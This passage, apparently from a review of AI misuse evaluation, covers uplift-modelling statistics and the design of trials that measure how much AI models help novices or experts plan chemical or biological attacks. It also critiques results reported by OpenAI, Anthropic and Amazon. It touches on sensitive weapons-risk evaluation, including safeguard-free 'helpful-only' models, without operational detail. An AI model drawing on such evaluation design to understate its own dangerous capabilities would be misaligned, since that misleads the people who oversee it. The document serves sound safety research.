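U<sub>R</sub> and U<sub>L</sub> are the uplifts on the right and left, s² is the remaining variance of the outcome, and each N is the number of treated (T) or control (C) people on one side. A small N in any of the four groups increases the denominator and lowers the score.

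An uplift tree divides people into groups whose uplifts look different, so estimating uplift from the same data will exaggerate those differences. "Honest" trees avoid this by using half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the uplift in each group. A causal forest averages many trees, each built on a different random sample, and can give a confidence interval for each person's uplift.

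Honesty leaves only half the data for choosing splits and half for estimating effects. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) reports that it often reduced performance. Honesty also doesn't prevent tiny leaves. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) proves that standard splitting rules can produce leaves with very few people, even when the treatment is random and has the same effect on everyone. The estimates can then be accurate on average but badly wrong for the people in those leaves. Setting a minimum leaf size helps, but it can obscure real differences in effect.

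All these methods need far more people than estimating the average effect does. Radcliffe and Surry's rule of thumb is that the uplift multiplied by the number of people in each arm should be at least 500. For an uplift of 0.1 percentage points, that means 500,000 people per arm. Even a rise from 20% to 40% would need 2,500 per arm, although 79 per arm are enough to detect the average effect.

### Scoring a model when no individual effect is known

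No one can observe an individual's uplift, so an analyst has to check a model's predictions on groups. The analyst takes people from a randomized trial whose data wasn't used to build the model, ranks them by predicted uplift, divides the ranking into groups, and compares outcomes between the two arms within each group.

Suppose each slice has 1,000 treated and 1,000 control customers.

| Slice by predicted uplift | Treated buyers | Control buyers | Extra sales | Running total | Running total if targeting at random |
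|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle third | 150 | 130 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Bottom third | 90 | 110 | −20 | 60 | 60 |

The model has ranked the thirds correctly. Treating the top two thirds gains 80 sales, while treating everyone gains only 60 because the offer puts off people in the bottom third. A response model would rank the middle third first, since its treated customers buy most often, but treating that third would gain only 20 sales, compared with 60 from treating the top third.

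The Qini curve plots the running total of extra sales against the share of people treated. Here it rises from 0 to 60 to 80, then falls back to 60, while random targeting gives a straight line from 0 to 60. The Qini score is the area between the two. Its height above the line is 40 at both one third and two thirds, which gives an area of 26.7, or 0.44 after dividing by the total gain of 60. When the arms differ in size, the running total is

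treated buyers − control buyers × (number treated ÷ number of controls).

Some authors plot the difference in purchase rates multiplied by the total number of people so far, and call this the uplift curve. It has the same shape when the arms are the same size.

Real campaigns can show the same pattern. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) describes an insurance company's phone campaign in which the observed uplift was 5.94 percentage points among the fifth of clients with the highest predicted uplift and −6.02 points among the fifth with the lowest.

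The Qini score depends only on how a model ranks people by predicted uplift. Adding 5 points to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, even though some sleeping dogs would then have a positive predicted uplift. Li demonstrated the problem with data from the job training programme that LaLonde studied. When the policy was to treat everyone with a positive predicted uplift, choosing a model by its Qini score worked no better than choosing one at random. Adjusting the cut-off removed 81% of the resulting loss.

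The score can also be unreliable for outcomes such as spending. On 100 simulated versions of a standard dataset, Li found almost no correlation (0.07) between models' Qini rankings and their accuracy rankings. On two other groups of simulated data, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39, and Li could not explain the difference.

### How stable the estimates are

Many researchers test uplift models on a dataset from the advertising company Criteo. It covers almost 14 million people, 85% of whom were assigned to see ads. The dataset combines several trials, and Criteo later corrected biases introduced by combining them. According to *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021), the correction lowered the estimated average increase in website visits from 68.7% to 27.0%.

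Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, tested four methods on the corrected data. The S-learner had the highest Qini score, 0.376, followed by the X-learner at 0.362, the T-learner at 0.350 and a causal forest at 0.252. The 20% of people the S-learner ranked highest accounted for 77.7% of the extra visits. Singh split the data into training and test sets only once and gave no error bars for the Qini scores, so the small gaps between the top three may be noise. The causal forest had much less data than the other methods.

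Predictions for individuals were far less certain. For 98% of people, the causal forest's 95% interval included both positive and negative effects. It lay entirely above zero for 1.9% and entirely below zero for 0.1%. Even if the ads had no effect on anyone, valid 95% intervals would lie above zero for about 2.5% of people, so the 1.9% could easily include many false positives. A model can therefore be useful for choosing 200,000 people out of a million even when its predictions for individuals are mostly too uncertain to rely on.

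Even the ranking of methods is unstable with less data. Li ran the same methods on samples of 10,000 and 100,000 people from the Criteo data.

| Method | Rank with 10,000 people | Rank with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 1 | 1 |
| T-learner | 2 | 5 |
| R-learner | 3 | 6 |
| S-learner | 4 | 3 |
| DR-learner | 5 | 4 |
| X-learner | 6 | 2 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.03. The smaller sample left only about 19 control-arm visitors in each test set, which probably explains much of the instability. But Li compared only one pair of samples, and the larger one also gave the models more training data. A version of the transformed-outcome method scored higher than all six in both samples, though its lead over the causal forest was within the noise. The causal forest ranked first here but last in Singh's comparison, which is another reason not to trust a single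 ranking of methods.

### False findings in subgroups

Most trials are too small for an uplift model, so researchers compare a few subgroups, such as men and women or people treated early and late. With enough comparisons, at least one is likely to show a difference in effect by chance. If a treatment has the same effect on everyone and researchers run 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 54%.

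*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five stroke treatments that showed no significant benefit overall but seemed to help one subgroup. Researchers then ran a second trial of each treatment on that kind of patient. Four of these trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth was stopped early for futility and its results were never published. Bath and colleagues chose these examples instead of searching systematically, but they knew of no individual stroke trial in which this approach had succeeded.

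One of the five had unusually good support. In a trial of 4,011 patients, glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure, had no clear effect overall, but it roughly halved the odds of a worse outcome among the 271 patients who entered within six hours of their stroke. Although the researchers tested 15 subgroups, they had defined this one in advance, the effect had a plausible biological explanation, and a small earlier trial pointed the same way. In the follow-up trial, which treated 1,149 patients even sooner, the odds of a worse outcome were 25% higher with the drug, with an interval from 3% lower to 60% higher.

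A common mistake is to find a significant effect in one subgroup but not in another and conclude that the effects differ. Suppose an AI model raises novices' scores by 12 points and experts' by 6, each with a standard error of 5. Only the novices' gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is 6 points with a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7, so its 95% interval runs from −8 to 20. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, says researchers should use an interaction test, which tests whether the subgroups' effects differ from each other. In one survey it cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used such a test.

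Interaction tests need large samples. With two subgroups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Subgroup tests in a biology trial with a few hundred novices or fewer will therefore miss many real differences. A non-significant result in such a trial doesn't show that everyone gained equally, and a striking gain in one subgroup needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

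## Choosing the control condition and the participants in AI uplift trials

Researchers running an uplift trial must decide what the control arm may use, who takes part and what the treatment arm receives. Random assignment doesn't settle any of these decisions, and each can change the estimated uplift a great deal.

### What the control arm may use

Misuse trials often give the control arm internet access but no AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, used this design, as did *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), whose tasks needed only a computer. Practitioners also told Paskov and colleagues about studies that gave the control arm access to human experts or other software.

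Suppose 24% of novices complete a task with a new model and internet access. The table shows the uplift under four hypothetical control conditions.

| What the control arm may use | Success rate in control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 14 points |
| Internet and last year's best free model | 18% | 6 points |
| Internet and a competitor's current model | 22% | 2 points |
| Internet and a human tutor | 28% | −4 points |

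The new model's users did equally well in every row. The internet-only figure includes whatever earlier models made possible, while the comparison with last year's free model shows what the new model adds for someone who has already downloaded the old one. People with a tutor did better than people with the model, but the model might still help someone who has a tutor. To find out, researchers would have to give both arms a tutor and only one arm the model.

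An internet-only control is becoming harder to arrange. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, point out that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI now generates some of what people find online. Anthropic has described its control condition as 2023-level online resources. Researchers can approximate that by blocking certain search engines and websites. This gives them a fixed point of comparison, though no attacker in 2026 would be limited to those resources.

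A developer that lets anyone download its model may care more about how the model compares with those people can already download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used its new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model. They had five hours to write a plan and could use only their assigned model. Most people in each arm scored zero, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material biological uplift.

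The trial had no arm without AI, so it couldn't measure either model's uplift over the internet. Low scores still limit how much a model could have helped, since scores without AI couldn't have been below zero. But ten people are too few to rule out rare successes. If a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten would fail. One Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that arm's points.

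### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Reflection AI chose this comparison to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools make possible. Marginal risk is worth measuring because it helps keep safety measures in proportion to the harm they prevent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

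The estimate depends on which tools count as available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already released. It reports that developers don't consistently specify which they use. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own current systems or only those of its competitors.

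With a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points, every developer can truthfully report an uplift of 3 points even though the success rate has risen to 25%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of unnoticed build-up a "boiling frog" scenario.

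Small steps are also much harder to detect. By the sample-size formula for comparing success rates, a trial needs about 1,770 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 13%, and over 3,100 per arm for the rise from 22% to 25%. It needs only 97 per arm for the whole rise from 10% to 25%. Five trials of ordinary size, each with the previous model as its control, would probably find no significant uplift at any step.

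The problem is worse for downloadable models, because a developer can't withdraw them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable. But it argues against making open releases depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release, calling this a "slippery slope".

Some companies also compare themselves with competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. These companies reason that their safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model without them is available. Williams and colleagues reply that weakening the safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know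 about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models can have complementary strengths.

A three-arm trial could measure both the marginal and the cumulative change. One arm would have only the internet, the second the best freely available model, and the third the new model. This would take about 50% more participants than a two-arm trial. The internet-only condition would have to stay the same from one trial to the next, or it would become a moving baseline too.

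### Who stands in for an attacker

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students, professionals or experts. These people's motives and constraints differ from an attacker's, and their skills often do too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may have specialist knowledge that many attackers lack. Participants who work together may also help each other when the trial is supposed to measure what each can do alone.

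Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying an hourly wage that suits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. However, a bonus also gives people in the control arm a reason to use AI secretly.

Researchers disagree about whether trials should focus on experts or novices. One argument for experts is that they will probably benefit from a new model first, since they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a trial finds uplift in novices, experts may have had dangerous help for a long time. Some past attackers were also highly trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior US Army biodefence researcher. Someone with partial training may lack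 only one or two skills, which a model might supply.

The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people without training in biology and 200,000 with doctorates in it, and that one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass death. That makes 300 would-be attackers among the novices and an average of 0.2 among the experts. A model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as much as a novice's to cause as many extra successful attacks by experts as by novices. This is possible, for example if the model raised the chance by 0.01 percentage points for novices and 15 points for experts. The calculation assumes that the desire to attack is equally common in both groups and that their attacks would do equal damage, and either assumption could be badly wrong.

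Novices are also easier to study. Experts are scarce, and their experience can range from a recent degree to 20 years of running a laboratory, so a small trial can easily end up with unbalanced arms. A crossover design would avoid this, but it needs two tasks of equal difficulty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates expert uplift trials as the most relevant to biological risk, but notes that only Anthropic currently runs them and that nobody else can replicate them.

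"Attacker" covers more than two levels of skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can act on information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders can get around checks that would stop others. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different users and levels of expertise, which seems better than choosing between novices and experts. People with a first degree in biology would be a sensible addition, since they far outnumber experts and have fewer gaps to fill than novices.

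### What the treatment arm receives

"Access to AI" can refer to many treatments. Participants with several models may do better because they can check one model's answers against another's. A trial that provides several models is useful for estimating what AI as a whole can add, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model a developer is about to release.

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures the help an ordinary user would get, while a trial without them measures the help the model could give if the safeguards failed. If a trial with safeguards finds little uplift, the model may have refused to help, so the result is weak evidence of what the model is able to do.

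A single trial can test both versions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-arm Anthropic trial from 2024 with 30 experts. The trial used a standard version of the company's Claude 3 model and a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions without also training it to refuse harmful ones.

Uplift depends on how well people use the model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone new to AI might show little uplift, but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of participants who don't realise they can upload a picture of their experiment and ask what went wrong. Others rely on the model so much that they forget they can search the web.

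Most of the practitioners that McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in safety tests should have some training or experience in using AI. If only the treatment arm gets the training, its participants may also learn useful biology from it, so it is better to train both arms. A trial with untrained participants estimates how much a model helps people today, but a developer may need to know how much it will help in a few years, when people are better at using AI. Thorough training roughly simulates that added skill.

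The time allowed can range from hours to months. Reflection AI's participants had an afternoon, which is enough time to write a plan but not to acquire a practical skill. A longer trial is more realistic, but it gives participants more opportunities to break the rules and the developer more time to change the model.

### What can go wrong during a trial

A developer can change a model without telling the researchers studying it. A practitioner designing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests and that its earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If participants have different versions at the same time, differences between versions can also distort the comparison. Researchers can ask the developer to keep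 one version available for the whole trial, and can record which version each participant used. They can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where nobody else can update it.

Contamination is a bigger problem than in most drug trials, because people in the control arm can open a chatbot at home. This makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and keeping the two arms apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that people could admit without penalty that they had used AI.

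Removing rule-breakers from the data, as some practitioners would, can bring back selection bias, for instance if the control participants who cheat are the most determined ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a safer approach, with an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result and an estimate for compliers as a check.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can't blind them to it. Those who expect AI to help may try harder or trust it too much. Researchers can still blind the graders by removing identifying details and shuffling the submissions. When both arms use AI, researchers can also blind participants to which model they have, as Reflection AI did by giving its two models aliases. Participants' expectations distort an estimate of the model's technical ability, but they may belong in an estimate of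 real misuse, because real attackers would have expectations too.

Control participants may work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which makes the uplift look smaller, or become discouraged and give up, which makes it look larger. Paying both arms the same and promising the control arm access to the model afterwards may reduce both reactions. The guidelines also recommend giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features disabled.

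The guidelines advise recording how long participants work and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. If people with a model keep going because they are making progress, their extra effort is part of the model's effect, so adjusting for it would hide some of the uplift.

### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may not reflect how developers run their own trials.

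Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from the interviews, including the choice of control, recruitment, skill with AI, changes to the model, contamination and expectations. They judged that only changes to the model were specific to AI systems, with little or no precedent in earlier trials. For the choice of control, skill with AI, contamination and expectations, they found precedents but thought the standard remedies inadequate.

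The other three challenges are measurement, documentation and interpretation. A trial can usually test only one or a few ways of causing harm, so finding no uplift in those doesn't rule out uplift in others. Developers often leave out basic details, and one practitioner complained that readers may not even be able to tell from published reports whether participants had a day or a week. Results also go out of date quickly, because testing a newer model means recruiting new participants.

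Paskov and colleagues list nine solutions, which include most of the countermeasures above. They also propose shared libraries of tasks, so that teams don't each have to invent their own, and pilot runs with AI agents to find badly designed tasks cheaply. Companies could work with researchers when they release a product in stages, since the people still waiting for access form a comparison group. For sensitive studies, an advisory board could decide which details to publish and which to share only with selected readers. These are mostly suggestions from experience, and the interviews can't show how well they work.

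*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations that address similar concerns. For instance, researchers should measure participants' AI skills and subject knowledge before randomizing them, and stratify by both. They should also be able to state their result in one sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the effect and the period, which would prevent much of the confusion over baselines. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

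### Is a stricter significance level right for safety tests?

The guidelines propose a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. This lowers the chance of finding an effect when the model has none from 5% to 0.5%. They propose the stricter level because early studies set precedents in a young field, and because researchers can analyse their data in many ways until something looks significant. Looser levels may be acceptable for direct replications and for preregistered trials with over 1,000 people per group.

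Tightening the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to about 13.3, so a trial needs 70% more participants for the same power. If 5% of the control arm succeeds, a trial of 110 people, the median size, split equally between the arms, has an 80% chance of detecting a success rate of about 23% in the treatment arm at the 0.05 level. At 0.005, the treatment arm's rate has to reach about 30% for the same chance of detection.

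If the sample size stays the same, the stricter level misses more real effects. A trial with 80% power at the 0.05 level has only about 50% power at 0.005. Suppose developers test 1,000 models in such trials, and 100 of the models give exactly the dangerous uplift the trials were designed to detect while the other 900 give none.

| | Level of 0.05 | Level of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models detected | 80 | 50 |
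| Dangerous models missed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless models wrongly found to give uplift | about 23 | about 2 |

(The false alarms are half of what the levels imply, because the other half of the errors would wrongly show that a model makes people worse.)

The stricter level prevents about 20 false alarms but misses 30 additional dangerous models. This is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about one and a half times as bad as a missed danger. That could easily be true in a study of office productivity. In a biological weapons test, a false alarm might delay a useful product or add unnecessary safeguards, but a missed danger could contribute to many deaths. A level of 0.005 therefore seems wrong for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, unless the trial is large enough to keep its power high.

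The guidelines advise treating evidence as a matter of degree, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and reporting the effect size with its confidence interval, rather than ignoring results that miss the 0.005 threshold. If a developer reports "no significant uplift", readers may mistakenly conclude that the model is safe.

A strict significance level makes more sense if the developer has to prove that the uplift is small. The trial would then start from the assumption that the model adds at least, say, 10 points, and the developer would need evidence to reject it. A false positive would mean declaring a dangerous model safe, which is the error a strict level should prevent. The guidelines suggest equivalence tests, which work in a similar way, for studies where researchers expect little or no effect.

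Under this approach, a developer can't pass by running a small trial. With 55 people per arm and a success rate of about 5% in both, the trial could rule out uplifts above roughly 7 points at a one-sided level of 0.05, but only those above about 11 points at 0.005. So at the stricter level it couldn't rule out an uplift of 10 points, even though the two arms did equally well.

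## What desk-based trials have found

In a desk-based trial, participants write a plan, answer questions or complete an exercise on a computer. Nobody handles chemicals or pathogens, so these trials are safer and cheaper than laboratory ones. Most published trials of AI misuse are desk-based. Their main weakness is that an expert usually has to judge how good a plan is without anyone trying it out.

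### Two early trials

RAND published one of the earliest desk-based trials in 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). But with so few teams, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one and a half standard deviations, large enough for the average team with a model to beat about 93% of the teams without one.

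OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five tasks in a session of up to five hours, though most finished in about three. An expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, and another expert checked the scores.

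GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The experts used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public version, which sometimes did. The trial therefore can't show whether experts gained more because of their expertise or because they had a more helpful model.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple tests using the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The trial had five outcomes, five tasks and two groups of people, or 50 combinations, and dividing 0.05 by 50 gives 0.001. With 25 people per arm, this stricter level would raise the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect from about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations.

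OpenAI noted in a footnote to its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons had hidden a worrying result. That correction makes sense for someone who wants to know which of 50 separate effects are real. But a safety test has one main question, and total accuracy would have been a sensible way to answer it, provided OpenAI had chosen that measure before seeing the data. OpenAI acknowledged that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. The trial is probably best read as weak evidence of a small gain.

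### Anthropic's planning trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. That trial tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

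The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. These ratios don't measure how much more likely a plan is to work, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. If a critical failure is enough to stop a plan, none of these plans would have worked as written, and the ratio of success rates would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

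The groups were also small, and Anthropic reports each score with a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points without explaining what the margin is. If it is a standard deviation, both models clearly helped, but if it is a standard error, the gain from Sonnet 4 could easily be chance and the gain from Opus 4 is borderline. Anthropic thought the Opus 4 result was close enough to its threshold for concern to justify stronger safeguards.

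Anthropic has also run trials with biologists who have doctorates or similar training but no background in biological weapons. Participants write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report Anthropic published with the model) gives participants' scores with each model and the ratio of each score to the control group's. Dividing each score by its ratio gives the control scores in this table.

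| Model | Score without it | Score with it | Ratio | Difference | Average critical failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.8 points | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.4% | 49.8% | 1.82 | 22.4 points | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.9% | 66.8% | 1.97 | 32.9 points | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio barely rose, but the difference grew by almost half. The control group's score rose too, probably because both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two. If Anthropic had compared Opus 4.5 with the earlier control group, the ratio would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to use each trial's own control group, because extra time also helps people who have no model. But ratios become harder to increase as the control score rises. With a control score of 33.9%, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 2.95.

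Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in 2026. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Participants had 16 hours of working time over three days. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written.

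Some accounts of this trial give average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it. The card reports that people with the model did significantly better than the control group, but it shows the average scores only in a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the control group's score as 0.27. If the score with the model was 0.64, the uplift is 1.7 times using a control score of 0.37, or 2.4 times using 0.27. The comparison also includes an earlier trial with its own control group, so one of these accounts may have used the wrong group. Either control score is an unreliable baseline because it is an average over six people.

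People using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5 in the earlier trial. This doesn't show that the newer model was worse, because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day and each average comes from a different set of ten people.

### When the baseline is three people or a guess

Anthropic's control groups have shrunk as its models have improved. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reported "significant uplift" but gave no scores for the two groups. With so few people, the uplift would be significant at the 5% level on a standard rank test only if the chemists with the model outscored the control chemists in at least 20 of the 21 pairings.

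Other Anthropic exercises had no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders rated no plan as both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Five three-person teams later did a similar exercise with Mythos 5 and reported moderate to high uplift, though every plan had critical gaps. These judgements of uplift are opinions about what people would have done without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

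In a harmless exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a disease. The pairs spent 16 hours on it with Mythos 5. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work 20 to 48 times faster. No pair tried the task without AI, so this range depends on the graders' guesses.

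Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. But if all six pairs were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a repeat with two specialist and three generalist pairs, in which the specialists did slightly better. Graders could not reliably distinguish the two groups' submissions. The results are consistent with the model narrowing the gap, but there were too few teams to estimate by how much.

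Seven of nine participants in the repeat thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, but people who have just finished a task with a tool are poor judges of how they would have done without it. Experts who only evaluated the model also disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated its help 3, equal to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0.

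The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports no comparison with an internet-only group. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic based most of its judgement about chemical and biological risk on weaknesses that people found while testing the model. Anthropic lists only automated biology tests in the contents of its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. It says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which is reasonable given what the trials cost. Weaker comparisons are harder to justify for its most capable models, which are the most likely to give dangerous help.

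### Novices who did worse than the model

Some desk-based trials use questions with known answers, so experts do not have to judge plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of questions and computer tasks to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no science background and answered shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

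Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points, which is large from such a low base. That makes novices with AI about three and a half times as accurate, but the paper's headline figure is 4.16 times. The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy. The paper describes the interval around it, from 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 4.16 does take 5% to about 18%.

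Novices scored higher with AI on seven of the eight sets. On one test of virology knowledge, for example, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The short-answer results depend heavily on the ten people in the non-science group, so they are weak evidence of how much gains vary from person to person.

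The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this left less for the models to do. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right information, and it would have been smaller if the control group had started with the right document. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

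On several tests, models working alone outscored novices who used them. Novices with AI scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test, while a model alone scored 49.2%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The average participant would have done much better by submitting that model's answers unchanged. Some novices probably rejected correct answers or chose the wrong one when models disagreed. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

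An uplift trial measures how much a particular group of people gained from a model, which can be much less than the model could have given them. A developer that finds little uplift should test the model alone on the same task. If the model does much better than the participants, the trial has probably underestimated what a more skilled user could achieve.

Mythos Preview produced a similar result in Anthropic's virology trial. When it wrote protocols without human help but with extra software tools, it averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts. The biologists who used it averaged slightly more, at 4.3.

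The gap may be smaller for someone who doesn't know which model to trust, because the 49.2% and 60.5% are scores for the best model on each test, which researchers can identify only after marking the answers. On some tests novices matched or beat the models. They scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, though a few participants had found some of the questions online. A model working alone is also better suited to short questions than to a real project, which requires someone to buy materials, notice problems and decide what to do next.

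Novices also had trouble telling when they were right. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. A would-be attacker has no answer key, so scoring overstates the value of a correct answer mixed in with several confident wrong ones.

### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Amazon published a much larger planning trial in July 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports results for 527 participants, although its listed group sizes add up to 531. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, and about two thirds had help from a model that Amazon had not yet released. In the first three domains, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. The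 nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

Amazon divided participants in each domain into three groups, most of them with about 45 people.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| Model only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

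The paper calls this a randomized trial, but the only step it describes in forming the groups is Amazon's attempt to balance their experience with language models. Participants didn't know which model they had.

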